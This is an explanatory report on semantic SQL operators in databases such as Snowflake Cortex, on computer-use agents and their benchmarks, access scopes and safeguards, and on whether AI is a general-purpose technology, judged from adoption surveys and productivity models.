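All four definitions refer to the model's answer, whether or not it is correct. A filter for cracked products returns the rows that *M* classifies as being about cracked products, so a shop that switches models changes what its query means, even if the SQL stays the same. This also weakens the rules that optimizers depend on. Two ordinary filters give the same result in either order, but Qi and colleagues point out that semantic filters do so only under restrictive conditions, such as when the model judges each row separately with its randomness turned off.

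Semantic operators are older than language models. Lao and colleagues trace them to the early 2010s, when systems such as CrowdDB sent questions like these to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which was slow and expensive. LOTUS, a research system, later provided operators that apply language models to tables in Python programs. Snowflake, Google's BigQuery and Databricks now offer AI functions in SQL, according to *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

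Joins are the most expensive operator because the number of pairs to compare is the product of the two tables' sizes. Trummer (2025), in *Implementing Semantic Join Operators Efficiently*, considers a website that matches 10,000 adverts with 10,000 searches, each about a paragraph long. Comparing every pair takes 100 million calls, which would have cost about $600,000 at GPT-4's old price of three cents per thousand tokens. At the ten cents per million tokens that OpenAI charges for its Decisions API, the same comparisons would cost about $2,000, which is still a lot for one query.

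### Snowflake's Cortex AISQL

Snowflake sells a cloud database that companies use to analyse their data, and Cortex AISQL is the part that runs semantic operators. The fullest account of it is *Cortex AISQL*, by Liskowski, Chen and colleagues (2025), who all work for Snowflake. The paper describes three ways to reduce the number of expensive model calls and reports large gains from each. Snowflake has an interest in good results, though two of the three sets of tests use public data.

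Liskowski and colleagues analysed the queries that customers ran from July to September 2025. Model calls accounted for most of the cost. Nearly 40% of the queries involved more than one table, and these took over 58% of the total running time. The researchers conclude that semantic joins are common, but the figures don't quite establish this. A query can match complaints to orders by order number, which is an ordinary join, and use the model only to filter the messages, much as their main example does.

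That example concerns a collection of research papers. A user wants papers from certain years whose abstracts discuss energy efficiency in databases and which include a chart of energy use on a particular test. Checking the date takes little computation, but checking the abstract requires a language model, and checking the charts requires a model that can read images, which usually costs more to run. Optimizers traditionally apply every condition before joining two tables, because joins used to take the most computation. Here that plan requires 110,000 model calls. A better plan, which requires 330, filters the papers by date and then by abstract, joins the remaining papers to their images, and checks the charts last.

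In tests on synthetic data and queries modelled on customers' work, this cost-aware ordering made queries 2 to 8 times faster. It was better to call the model after a join that produced fewer rows than it took in, but before one that produced more. The optimizer therefore has to estimate how many rows a join will produce, which Liskowski and colleagues say is hard in complex queries.

### Cascades

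A *model cascade* runs a cheap model on every row and sends only the uncertain rows to a stronger one. In Snowflake's version, the cheap model answers yes or no, and the software compares the probability it gave to "yes" with two thresholds. The software rejects the row if the probability is below the lower threshold, accepts it if the probability is at or above the upper one, and otherwise sends it to the stronger model. It learns the thresholds while the query runs by sending a sample of rows to the stronger model and comparing the two models' answers. If the query uses up its budget for the stronger model, the remaining uncertain rows keep the cheap model's answer.

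Suppose it would cost the shop £1,000 to have the strong model read a million complaints, and £100 to have the cheap model read them. If the cheap model reads them all and 15% of the rows go on to the strong model, the strong model adds £150, for a total of £250, a quarter of the original price. In general, the cascade costs (*r* + *d*) times the full price, where *r* is the cheap model's cost relative to the strong model's and *d* is the share of rows passed on, including any used to set the thresholds. If *r* is a tenth, the cascade saves nothing once *d* reaches 90%.

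*Recall* and *precision* measure how well a filter works. Recall is the share of true matches that the filter finds, and precision is the share of the rows it returns that are correct. The *F1 score* combines them into one number between 0 and 1, which is low if either is low.

Liskowski and colleagues summarise their cascades as 2 to 6 times faster than the strong model alone, at 90 to 95% of its quality. On the six public datasets they tested, the speedup ranged from 1.2 to 5.9 times, and the average running time fell by a factor of 2.9. The cascade's average F1 score was 0.777, compared with 0.659 for the weaker model alone and 0.812 for the strong model, which was itself well short of a perfect 1. The weaker model alone took 30% of the strong model's time and the cascade took 34%, so a much faster cascade would need a faster weaker model.

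### Joins rewritten as classification

Suppose the shop wants to match four reviews to six product categories. A semantic join calls the model once for each pair, which takes 24 calls. If the model sees one review and all six categories at once, it can pick the categories that apply, which takes only four calls. Snowflake automates this change. Before the query runs, a model reads the join's condition, the column names, some statistics and a few sample values, and determines whether the join is a classification task.

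The rewritten joins ran 15 to 70 times faster. In the largest improvement, on a set of CNN articles, the number of calls fell from 250,000 to 1,000 and the running time from 4.4 hours to 3.8 minutes. The tables had only 50 to 500 rows each. Larger tables should benefit more, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of rows.

The rewritten query often returned very different results from the original, although Liskowski and colleagues call the two equivalent, which in an ordinary database would mean that they returned the same rows. Average precision rose from 0.388 to 0.745, probably because a model given all the labels together can compare them, but average recall fell from 0.761 to 0.540. On a collection of European legal documents, the original join found 83% of the true matches and the rewritten one found 21%. A lawyer looking for every relevant law would much prefer the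 slower original, and may not know that the database ran the rewritten version instead.

### Independent tests

SemBench compares four systems on 55 queries over text, images and sound. It doesn't include Snowflake, and it isn't fully independent of the systems it does include, since Google staff and developers of Palimpzest and ThalamusDB, two of the research systems, worked on it. But BigQuery, Google's product, came last on filters, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. These are the averages for queries that all four systems could run, with quality on a scale from 0 to 1:

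| System | Filter quality | Filter cost | Join quality | Join cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOTUS | 0.896 | $0.34 | 0.614 | $2.74 |
| Palimpzest | 0.777 | $0.40 | 0.703 | $3.29 |
| ThalamusDB | 0.698 | $0.19 | 0.487 | $0.14 |
| BigQuery | 0.574 | $0.36 | 0.601 | $1.02 |

All four systems used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the differences come largely from the software around it. For filters, LOTUS and Palimpzest use long, detailed prompts, while ThalamusDB uses short ones, which cost less but give worse answers. For joins, Palimpzest has the model check every pair of rows. LOTUS first discards pairs whose texts have dissimilar meanings, which it identifies using lists of numbers like those used in retrieval. ThalamusDB puts ten rows from each table into one prompt and has the model find all the matches, an approach similar to one Trummer proposes.

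The filtering in LOTUS can fail badly when the texts that should be matched don't resemble each other. Trummer gives the example of prosecutors who want to find emails that contradict an executive's statements.

Some of the largest differences in cost came from how the systems handled queries that asked for only a few results, which has little to do with AI. LOTUS still checked every row, while the other systems could stop early. On three such queries, the most expensive system cost over 100 times as much as the cheapest. In two of the five scenarios, both with expensive joins between text and images, quality fell as the tables grew. The tests used a cheap 2025 model with its reasoning turned off. A current model would probably score higher, but LOTUS would still check every row unless it were changed to stop early.

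### Rare matches and COUNT

Suppose that 10,000 of the shop's million complaints really concern cracks. The filter finds 95% of these and wrongly accepts 2% of the rest.

| | Filter says yes | Filter says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Not cracked | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| Total | 29,300 | 970,700 | 1,000,000 |

The filter returns 29,300 rows, of which about a third are right. A COUNT therefore reports almost three times the true number of cracked products. The database counts the rows correctly, so the error comes from the model's answers. The filter classifies about 98% of all rows correctly, but a filter that rejected every row would classify about 99% correctly.

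In one of Snowflake's tests, a join between two tables of 100 rows, the version that used the language model to check every pair found 96% of the true matches, but only 2.9% of the pairs it returned were right. Joins are especially prone to false positives because most possible pairs don't match.

A COUNT can also be right by accident. If the filter missed 500 cracked products and wrongly accepted 500 others, the total would still be 10,000, even though 5% of the counted rows were wrong. Anyone using the list to contact customers would write to 500 people whose products weren't cracked.

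If the shop knows both error rates, it can correct the total. The number of true matches is (*C* − *fN*) / (*h* − *f*), where *C* is the count, *N* the number of rows, *h* the share of true matches found and *f* the share of other rows wrongly accepted. Here that is (29,300 − 20,000) / 0.93 = 10,000. But the correction is very sensitive to *f*. If the shop thinks *f* is 1.5%, it gets about 15,300, and if it thinks *f* is 2.5%, it gets about 4,600. It would do better to have somebody check a random sample of the 29,300 accepted complaints. If about 130 out of 400 are right, the filter has found roughly 9,500 real cracks, give or take about 1,300. The shop would still need to estimate how many the filter missed.

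A second model could also recheck the accepted rows, which would add only 29,300 calls to the original million. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first model's, 9,025 right rows and 396 wrong ones would remain. In practice, both models are likely to misclassify the same ambiguous messages, so the improvement would be smaller.

Comparisons between groups can go wrong too. A product with 100,000 complaints, none of them about cracks, would still appear to have 2,000 cracked items, so the products with the most complaints of any kind tend to look the most fragile. The error rate can also vary with what the analyst is studying. Kang (2025) notes in *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* that software for detecting cars in traffic video can fail more often in bad weather. A planner who used it to compare wet and dry days might wrongly conclude that traffic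 drops on wet days.

Rare matches also make cascades harder to tune. *PROBE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a query for airline logos in which only five of 230,400 pairs match. A random tenth of the pairs has a 59% chance of containing none of the five, so the software may have no example of what it is looking for. On 14 queries, most with few matches, LOTUS sent an average of 54.6% of the rows to the strong model and scored 0.485 on F1, compared with 0.797 when the strong model read everything. BARGAIN, another research system, aimed for 90% accuracy but scored 0.473 on F1, because rejecting the many rows that didn't match was enough to meet most of the accuracy target. The researchers' own system, PROBE, searches specifically for rare matches before it trains its cheap model, and it scored 0.762 while sending 12.8% of rows to the strong one. The researchers chose queries that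 suit their method, and on three others with more common matches, PROBE needed a larger sample to come close to the strong model.

### Queries that run but are wrong

A database rejects a query if the SQL is malformed or names a column that doesn't exist, but it can't check whether the query answers the question the user meant to ask. If a manager asks how many orders led to a complaint, a model might write a query that joins orders to complaints and counts the resulting rows. An order with three complaints is then counted three times. The query still runs and returns a believable number, so a manager who can't write SQL is unlikely to notice the error.

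*ESQ-Bench* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) calls such cases "silent semantic divergences", which are queries that run but return results with the wrong meaning. Some come from differences between database products. Oracle treats an empty piece of text as a missing value, while other major databases keep the two separate, so the same search for empty notes can find thousands of rows in one database and none in another.

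Business databases are also much larger than those in the older tests. Spider, a standard benchmark, has about five tables per database. Mishra and colleagues built test databases of up to 177 tables, with the abbreviated column names and missing documentation common in old company systems. Of the Claude Sonnet 4.6 queries that ran, 87.4% were correct on the simplest databases and 68.7% on the most complex. *GROUND* (2026) adds that the standard benchmarks don't test a company's own rules, such as its approved definition of a measure or which rows a user may see, so a model could pass them and still report revenue in a way the finance department doesn't accept.

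Liu and colleagues tested models on 465 tasks that require writing SQL with semantic operators. For the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, 99.4% of the queries ran but only 70.3% were right, so about 29% ran and gave a wrong result. Models released since then would probably do better, but these results show that a successful run is weak evidence that a query is right.

The answer keys are unreliable too. Jin and Zhu found mistakes in 52.8% of the examples they checked in a widely used part of BIRD, another standard benchmark, and in 62.8% of those they checked in Spider 2.0-Snow. One official answer swapped latitude and longitude, and another included kindergarten pupils in a count for grades 1 to 12. When the researchers corrected 100 BIRD examples and retested 16 systems, one system's score rose from 62% to 81%, moving it from seventh place to first. Liu and colleagues revised and rechecked the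 tasks they built from Spider 2.0-Snow, but some of the 29 apparent failures may still be errors in the key. The mistakes in the official answers also show that professional SQL writers produce queries that run but are wrong.

An expert can often find a text-to-SQL mistake by reading the query. With a semantic operator, the query may be correct while some of its million yes-or-no answers are wrong, so somebody has to read a sample of the rows. The answers can also change later. Snowflake may update the models behind its functions, so Liu and colleagues couldn't store the correct results for their tasks and had to rerun the reference query each time they tested a model. A shop that runs the same saved query every month could therefore see its count of cracked kettles rise only because the model had changed.

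## How does a model work through a browser, an operating system or a machine?

The shop's database and payment system accept requests from other programs, but the kettle maker's returns website has only a form for people to fill in. Every Friday, someone at the shop types order numbers into it to claim refunds for cracked kettles. A *computer-use agent* can fill in the same form. The harness sends the model a screenshot, and the model returns an action such as "click at 812, 440" or "type 48213". The harness carries out the action as if someone had used the mouse or keyboard, then sends a new screenshot. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished.

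Models used to be bad at locating where to click on a screen. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) reports that two years earlier, agents relied on marks drawn over the screen or on a second model that located the button. Current models write the coordinates of the click as ordinary text.

### Reading the screen

Some agents read a web page only as a picture. Others read its underlying code or its *accessibility tree*, according to *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a study of how to identify web agents. The accessibility tree is a structured list of the buttons, fields and other items on the screen, and programs provide it mainly for screen readers and similar aids. An entry might describe an enabled button named "Submit claim". The model can then pick the button by name instead of estimating its position.

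Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hybrid Computer Use* that the accessibility tree can be incomplete, because applications choose what to include in it. A chart that a program draws itself may have no entry, two buttons may share a name, and an item far down a long list may be missing until someone scrolls to it. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, built an interface that lets a model choose among screenshots, the tree and a command line. Models differed widely in what they used. When working through the desktop, GPT-5.4 used the tree for 80% of its calls, while Claude Opus 5.5 used screenshots and the mouse for 94%.

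The screen can also change between the screenshot and the click. If a pop-up window appears over the "Submit claim" button, the click lands on the pop-up. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues' software compares the current window layout with the last screenshot just before each click. If they differ, it blocks the click and sends the model a new screenshot. It also rejects an action on a button that has disappeared from the tree, and doesn't substitute a button with a similar name.

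*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most set-ups take two or three seconds to carry out an action and return the next screenshot. The researchers cut this delay to less than 30 milliseconds, but some screenshots then arrived before the program had responded. In one run, GPT-6 Astra opened a "Save As" window but received a screenshot that didn't show it. The window appeared in a second screenshot almost six seconds later.

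### A click compared with a function call

*OpenComputer* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same 343 computer tasks in two ways. Using screenshots and the mouse, the model took an average of 622 seconds per task. Using a command line, where it could run scripts and change files directly, it took 141 seconds. But it succeeded on 73.0% of the tasks through the screen and only 67.2% through the command line, even though the researchers left out applications that don't suit a command line.

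In a test on Apple computers, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 73.7% of tasks in a harness with a command line and ready-made recipes for common chores, but 39.2% with screen control alone, according to Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026). The recipes explain most of the gap. On tasks that no recipe covered, the harness gave no advantage, and most models did worse with it than with screen control alone.

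Aggarwal and Welleck ran a cleaner comparison by giving one model the same operations either as buttons on a screen or as functions to call. The scores were within four points of each other on all four kinds of task, and the buttons did better on two. The tasks involved finding routes and picking out objects in images, so the result may not carry over to spreadsheets. Still, a capable model's accuracy seems to depend less on whether it clicks buttons or calls functions than on whether somebody has already prepared a function for the job.

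Function calls are much easier to log than actions on a screen. The shop's support program can record "refund, order 48213, £34", whereas a screen agent's log contains coordinates and pictures that somebody has to interpret, which can lead to mistakes. *OpenComputer* compared two automatic ways of checking whether an agent had completed a task with people's judgements on 120 tasks. A program that read the application's stored data matched those judgements on 113 tasks, and a model that used the agent's log and screenshots matched them on 95. In a screenshot of a spreadsheet, two values typed into one cell can look just like values in two neighbouring cells.

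Function calls are also easier to forbid than clicks. The shop can leave a function out of the list of tools, but it can't remove a button from the kettle maker's website. Its harness can block the whole site or check each click, but a click's coordinates don't show whether the button is labelled "Save" or "Pay now". The accessibility tree helps if the website's developers labelled the button properly. Google offers businesses that use Gemini 3.5 Flash an optional setting that requires a person to confirm sensitive or irreversible actions, according to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*. For this to work, the system still has to recognise which clicks are irreversible.

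Website owners can also steer agents towards a safer route. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a standard notice in which owners can say how they would prefer agents to use the site, such as through its MCP server. An agent could still ignore the notice and use the form.

### Results on longer tasks

OSWorld, a widely used test of computer use, has about 360 tasks in ordinary desktop programs. Each task typically takes a person about two minutes. People score 72.4% on the test, and several models now score higher. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports 86.2% for a model that works only from screenshots.

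*OSWorld 2.0*, released in June 2026 by XLANG Lab and collaborators, is much harder. It has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent must file an expense claim on an old company website. It has to follow the instructions in a PDF, find receipts in an email account, match them to charges at a bank, and look up the employee's details in an earlier claim. A new email arrives partway through and changes what the claim should say. Two documents also contradict each other, and the agent is supposed to ask the user about the conflict. The websites are copies run by the researchers, so no real money moves.

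The researchers' software scores the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. An agent gets partial credit for the checkpoints it passes, but a task counts as finished only if the agent earns full credit. The table compares the best result in the original paper with later results that Wang and colleagues collected or produced. "Combined" means their interface with screenshots, the accessibility tree and a command line.

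| 2026 | Model | Interface | Tasks finished | Average credit | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Screen | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| September | Claude Opus 5 | Screen | 31.4% | 68.3% | $28 |
| October | Claude Opus 5 | Combined | 35.2% | 72.1% | $23 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | Combined | 32.4% | 72.4% | $10 |

Agents improved quickly and became much cheaper, though the June result used an earlier release of the tasks. Changing only the interface raised the share of tasks that Claude Opus 5 completed by almost four percentage points. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% with partial credit but completed only a third of the tasks. A partly correct expense claim, for example, still needs someone to find the mistakes. Anthropic's later results use a revision called OSWorld 2.1, and *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) lists them separately because both the task files and the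 harness settings changed.

The June agents could usually click the right things, but they lost track of instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task, and guessed when they should have asked the user. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes. Agents work fast, however. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra took about 15 minutes per task on 52 selected tasks and earned 75.0% of the credit.

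Agents are also inconsistent. In the test on Apple computers, the best set-up solved 85.2% of tasks at least once in four attempts, but only 58.6% all four times. It therefore succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for about a quarter of the tasks. If an agent filled in the kettle maker's form correctly once, that would be weak evidence that it would do so again next Friday.

### Assistants in the operating system

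An operating system such as Android or Windows runs every other program on a device, so its maker can let an assistant work across all of them. One way is to have each application declare the actions it offers, as Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* describes for Android. The developer of a note-taking app, for example, marks a function such as "create note", and Android adds it to a registry on the phone. An assistant can find the function there, check that it is enabled and call it. Google compares these functions to MCP tools. The app's developer decides which functions exist, so an assistant that uses only this route can't delete notes unless the developer has provided a function for it.

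The assistant needs a special permission to find and call these functions. In May 2026 only selected testers could use them with Gemini, Google's assistant. In September the permission was still limited to Google's own software and didn't appear in users' settings, according to The Geek's *ИИ получит больше власти в Android*.

Gemini can operate some Android apps by tapping through them. It opens the app on a virtual screen that the user doesn't have to watch, and stops just before checkout so the user can confirm the order. Siddiqui (2026) found in *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* that Android allows this only for apps on a list that Google keeps on its servers. The phone also checks each app's signing certificate, which shows who published it, so a fake copy of a listed app shouldn't pass. In India, Gemini can order from Zomato but not from its rival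 Swiggy, which isn't on the list. Declared functions, by contrast, control what an assistant can do inside each app.

Apple relies on actions that apps declare through a system called App Intents. According to ETV Bharat's *Apple Expands Siri AI App-Integration To All Developers* (2026), Apple let all developers start connecting their apps to its assistant, Siri AI, in November 2026, in a test version of iOS 27.3. Customers should get the new features within a few months. In Apple's example, a user who has booked a car through an app asks Siri to change the pickup address. Siri asks for permission before it reads another company's app, at least in the July test version that Phonandroid's *iOS 27 : cette nouveauté rend Siri plus utile que Gemini* describes.

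### What a logged-in session gives an agent

When someone signs in to a website, the site usually stores a small file called a cookie in the browser and treats later requests with that cookie as coming from the same person. An agent using that browser therefore has the same access to the site as the person. The kettle maker can't easily tell whether an employee or an agent submitted a claim on its website, and its log will probably show the employee's name.

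The agent gets access to everything in the account, including things it doesn't need for the task. To file the expense claim in *OSWorld 2.0*, an agent needs a few receipts, but it can open the whole inbox. In another task, an agent asked to publish a project's code could also publish a secret key left in one of the files. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) consider browser agents riskier than chat applications, partly because they can run in the background and make transactions directly.

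Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes a test feature designed to separate the agent from the user. The agent works on its own desktop, under its own Windows account, while the user can watch and take over. It can't open the user's files unless the user allows it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft explains how Windows 11's AI agents will get access*. Applications can also offer the agent MCP tools, and TechSpective (2025) reports that Windows routes calls to these tools through a component that handles identity, permissions and consent. Windows can therefore refuse a call regardless of the model's output, and its records can distinguish the agent from the user. But the separate account protects only what Windows controls, so if the user signs the agent in to a bank's website, the bank treats the agent as the customer.

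### A robot arm

Suppose the shop buys a two-armed robot to pack kettles. A language model could use the camera image to choose which kettle to pick up and where to put it, but it is too slow to run the motors. In a simulation of two robot arms and a gift box, Aggarwal and Welleck's model took about 0.4 seconds to write each action, while a physical arm's controller typically adjusts its motors hundreds of times a second. In a common arrangement, the model supplies the gripper's next position, and conventional control software plans the path and drives the motors.

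The controller can also reject a command, such as one for a position outside the arm's reach or a movement above the speed limit. A separate safety system can stop the motors if someone opens the gate. These checks use measurements and don't depend on how the model arrived at the command. They can't detect that the arm is packing the wrong kettle if its movements stay within the limits, just as a schema can't detect a wrong order number.

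General models are getting better at controlling robots. In Aggarwal and Welleck's simulation, a general model that they trained on 1,000 demonstrations succeeded in 56% of attempts, compared with 59% for a model designed for robots. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, another test with a simulated two-armed robot, while GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%. Because both tests were simulated, neither result shows how often a physical arm would fail.

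### More reach for the same model

Aggarwal and Welleck entered one agent design in four competitions and changed only the software it operated. The agent came first at marking parts of scanned rooms, such as the handle that opens a drawer, and won prizes for following objects through videos and for finding its way around buildings.

Companies can let a model operate more apps without changing the model. Gemini could operate six Android apps in March 2026 and more than 40 in July. By November Google's list had 134 entries, although 20 were for testing and some, such as Microsoft Word, didn't work yet. A shop can also extend a model's reach in a minute by signing the agent's browser in to a website. If someone signs it in to the shop's bank so that it can check whether a kettle maker has paid, the model can also reach the page for sending money.

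## Is AI a general-purpose technology, and will it stay inside existing software?

Economists use the term *general-purpose technology* for the few inventions, such as steam power and electricity, that change how most other industries work. In the standard account, published by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg in 1995, such a technology can serve many sectors, keeps improving, and leads the industries that adopt it to invent things of their own. Those inventions increase demand for the core technology, which gives its makers a reason to improve it, and the improvement makes further inventions worthwhile. *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?* (Vannuccini and Prytkova, 2021) points out that this loop can also run in reverse. For example, if few software companies build on language models, the makers of the models earn less and improve them more slowly, which gives software companies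 even less reason to build on them.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described most general-purpose technologies as "enabling technologies", which open up opportunities "rather than offering complete, final solutions" (quoted in Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*). Their example was the electric motor. Older factories used belts to carry power from a steam engine to the machines. Wires and motors wasted less energy, and they also let owners arrange the machines differently, though the owners had to work out for themselves what to change.

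The theory therefore fits Dyson's prediction that AI would matter commercially as an ingredient of other products, but it leaves open which products. Factory owners put motors into old buildings and later designed new buildings around them, so an enabling technology can start inside existing equipment and later make it obsolete. A language model could likewise become part of the shop's current support program, or of a very different program that replaces it.

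### Improvement and knock-on inventions

In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) tested generative AI against each part of the definition and concluded that it qualifies. They found the evidence clearest for continuing improvement, somewhat weaker for knock-on inventions, and weakest for wide adoption.

Their standard for improvement excludes gains that come only from spending more on computers, since productivity rises only when the same inputs achieve more. AI still meets it. Better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024. Graphics chips, which do most of the computing, also became much better value. In 2007, $349 bought 0.3 trillion calculations a second, and in 2024, $299 bought 15.1 trillion, so the price of a given amount of computing fell by about 24% a year. The cost of completing tasks has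 fallen too, for example on the long desktop tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

Baily and colleagues list knock-on inventions such as assistants inside programming tools, design systems that generate many valid versions of a product, and changes to a protocol for exchanging hospital records so that it supports AI. These examples come from many fields, but listing them doesn't show how much they are worth. The paper also cites a McKinsey survey in which more than 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. The thousands of MCP servers are better evidence of the feedback that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described, since each useful server makes the next model more valuable to its customers.

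### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. From 19 October to 1 November 2026, 24.2% of employers said yes, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Other surveys give very different numbers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three American surveys, and IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026) reports the OECD's estimates for its member countries.

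| Survey | Date | What it measures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | December 2025 | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| US Census Bureau | October 2026 | Firms that use AI | 24% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | November 2025 | Workers who use generative AI for work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | November 2025 | Share of the workforce employed by firms that use AI | 78% |
| OECD | 2025 | Firms with at least 10 employees that use AI | 20% |
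| OECD | 2025 | Firms with at least 250 employees that use AI | 52% |

Allen thinks the gaps arise mainly because the American surveys count different things. A count of firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a national supermarket chain. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employ more than half of all workers.

Weighting by employment explains only part of the gap. It raises the share of firms using AI in the Census survey from 18% to 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. That leaves unexplained 46 of the 60 percentage points between the Census figure and the 78% from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which questions senior executives. Allen suggests that executives may know more about what their firms use or may feel pressure to report using AI, and that Census respondents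 may think the survey refers only to substantial use.

A firm can also count as a user without using AI much. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in the Census paper that 57% of the firms that use AI do so in only one to three business functions, most often sales and marketing. About 66% use it only to assist with tasks, not to replace or create any. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found that they themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

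AI use also varies by industry. In May 2026, about 40% of American firms in the information sector used AI, compared with about 14% of retailers, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). But Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's definition of a general-purpose technology requires only the potential for use in many sectors. Generative AI meets that test fairly easily, even though most firms still say they don't use it.

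### Counting AI inside other products

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It then changed the question to "in any of its business functions", and the share saying yes rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). For example, a shop that used AI only to sort complaints could truthfully answer no to the old question but yes to the new one.

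The old question also produced at least one misleading trend. Using data from that question, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* reported that business adoption was levelling off and had fallen sharply at the largest firms. A chart by Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, shows that under the new wording, use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

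The European Union's survey asks firms whether they use any of eight listed AI technologies for any purpose. About five times as many European firms use AI for some purpose as use it in production. The St. Louis Fed's researchers applied the European pattern to American firms and estimated that 34% use AI, twice the share the Census Bureau measured with its new question. They think a list of specific technologies may help firms report AI use that a general question misses.

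Augmented software is especially easy to miss. A shop owner may know that the business rents a support program but not that the supplier has added an AI model to it. Baily and colleagues expect AI in office programs such as Microsoft 365 to become so ordinary that firms and workers may not know they are using it. Payment records miss it too. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* covers 4.6 million firms and counts those that have paid for an AI service, but it leaves out AI features inside other applications, so a firm whose accounting program gained a model at no extra charge would not count as an adopter.

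The Census question changed again on 19 October 2026, after an executive order renamed AI "Super Intelligence". The share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, though nobody has shown that the new name caused this. The share answering yes fell slightly, from 24.6% to 24.2%, but among firms that gave a definite answer it rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. If every firm that answered "do not know" was using AI, the true share would be 38.1%, or higher if some firms that answered no were also using it.

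### One technology or an infrastructure

Vannuccini and Prytkova agree that AI keeps improving and leads to inventions elsewhere, but they object to treating it as a single technology. An AI product needs algorithms, computing power, data and a defined setting to act in. Chips come from a mature industry with a few very large makers, while the market for data is much less transparent. Vannuccini and Prytkova therefore compare AI to a *large technical system*, such as a telephone network or the internet, whose parts must work together. They also point to high set-up costs and the market power of a few producers.

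Part of their argument is out of date. In 2021, they wrote that a neural network was, with rare exceptions, tied to the task it performed and so was not very general. A single language model can now sort complaints, write SQL and read screenshots. Their point about infrastructure is more persuasive now that so many programs depend on the same few suppliers.

The two descriptions are compatible. Baily and colleagues' list of general-purpose technologies includes the railway, electricity and the internet, all of which needed large networks. The first description is more useful for asking what adopters will invent, and the second for asking who controls the supply. Agrawal and colleagues mention that AI may instead be just the latest extension of information technology, which has been spreading since the 1950s. In that case, it would be natural for AI to arrive as an upgrade to existing programs.

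### Why output can fall before it rises

General-purpose technologies often take years to raise productivity because businesses have to change how they work. Economists call these changes *co-invention*. In *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, Helpman and Trajtenberg modelled the delay as a cycle in which output and productivity grow slowly or decline until enough compatible equipment and products exist. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson later called a similar pattern the *productivity J-curve* because a graph of measured productivity dips before it climbs. They attribute the dip to investments that are "intangible and often unmeasured" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2019).

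Suppose a retailer has 100 staff and produces £10 million of output a year. For two years, it assigns five of them to rebuild its workflows while the other 95 do the normal work. The five correct the product codes, rewrite the returns policy as rules that a program can check, and train their colleagues. When they return to their normal work, the new workflows let everyone produce 8% more.

| Year | Staff on normal work | Measured output | Change from start | Total gain or loss so far |
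|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | £10.0m | 0% | £0 |
| 1 | 95 | £9.5m | −5% | −£0.5m |
| 2 | 95 | £9.5m | −5% | −£1.0m |
| 3 | 100 | £10.8m | +8% | −£0.2m |
| 4 | 100 | £10.8m | +8% | +£0.6m |

The retailer pays for the same number of hours throughout, so its measured productivity also falls by 5% in the first two years. But the five staff were making something valuable that the accounts didn't record as output. If their work was worth the £0.5 million a year that the retailer gave up, the retailer's true output never fell. From year 3, the measured gain overstates the improvement in efficiency, because part of the gain is a return on £1 million of unrecorded investment.

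Once the rebuilding is finished, a firm recovers the cost in *sd*/*g* years, where *s* is the share of labour moved, *d* is the number of years that labour was away and *g* is the later productivity gain. For the retailer, this is (0.05 × 2) / 0.08, or 1.25 years. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. If that were the whole gain, the retailer would need about seven years to recover its costs.

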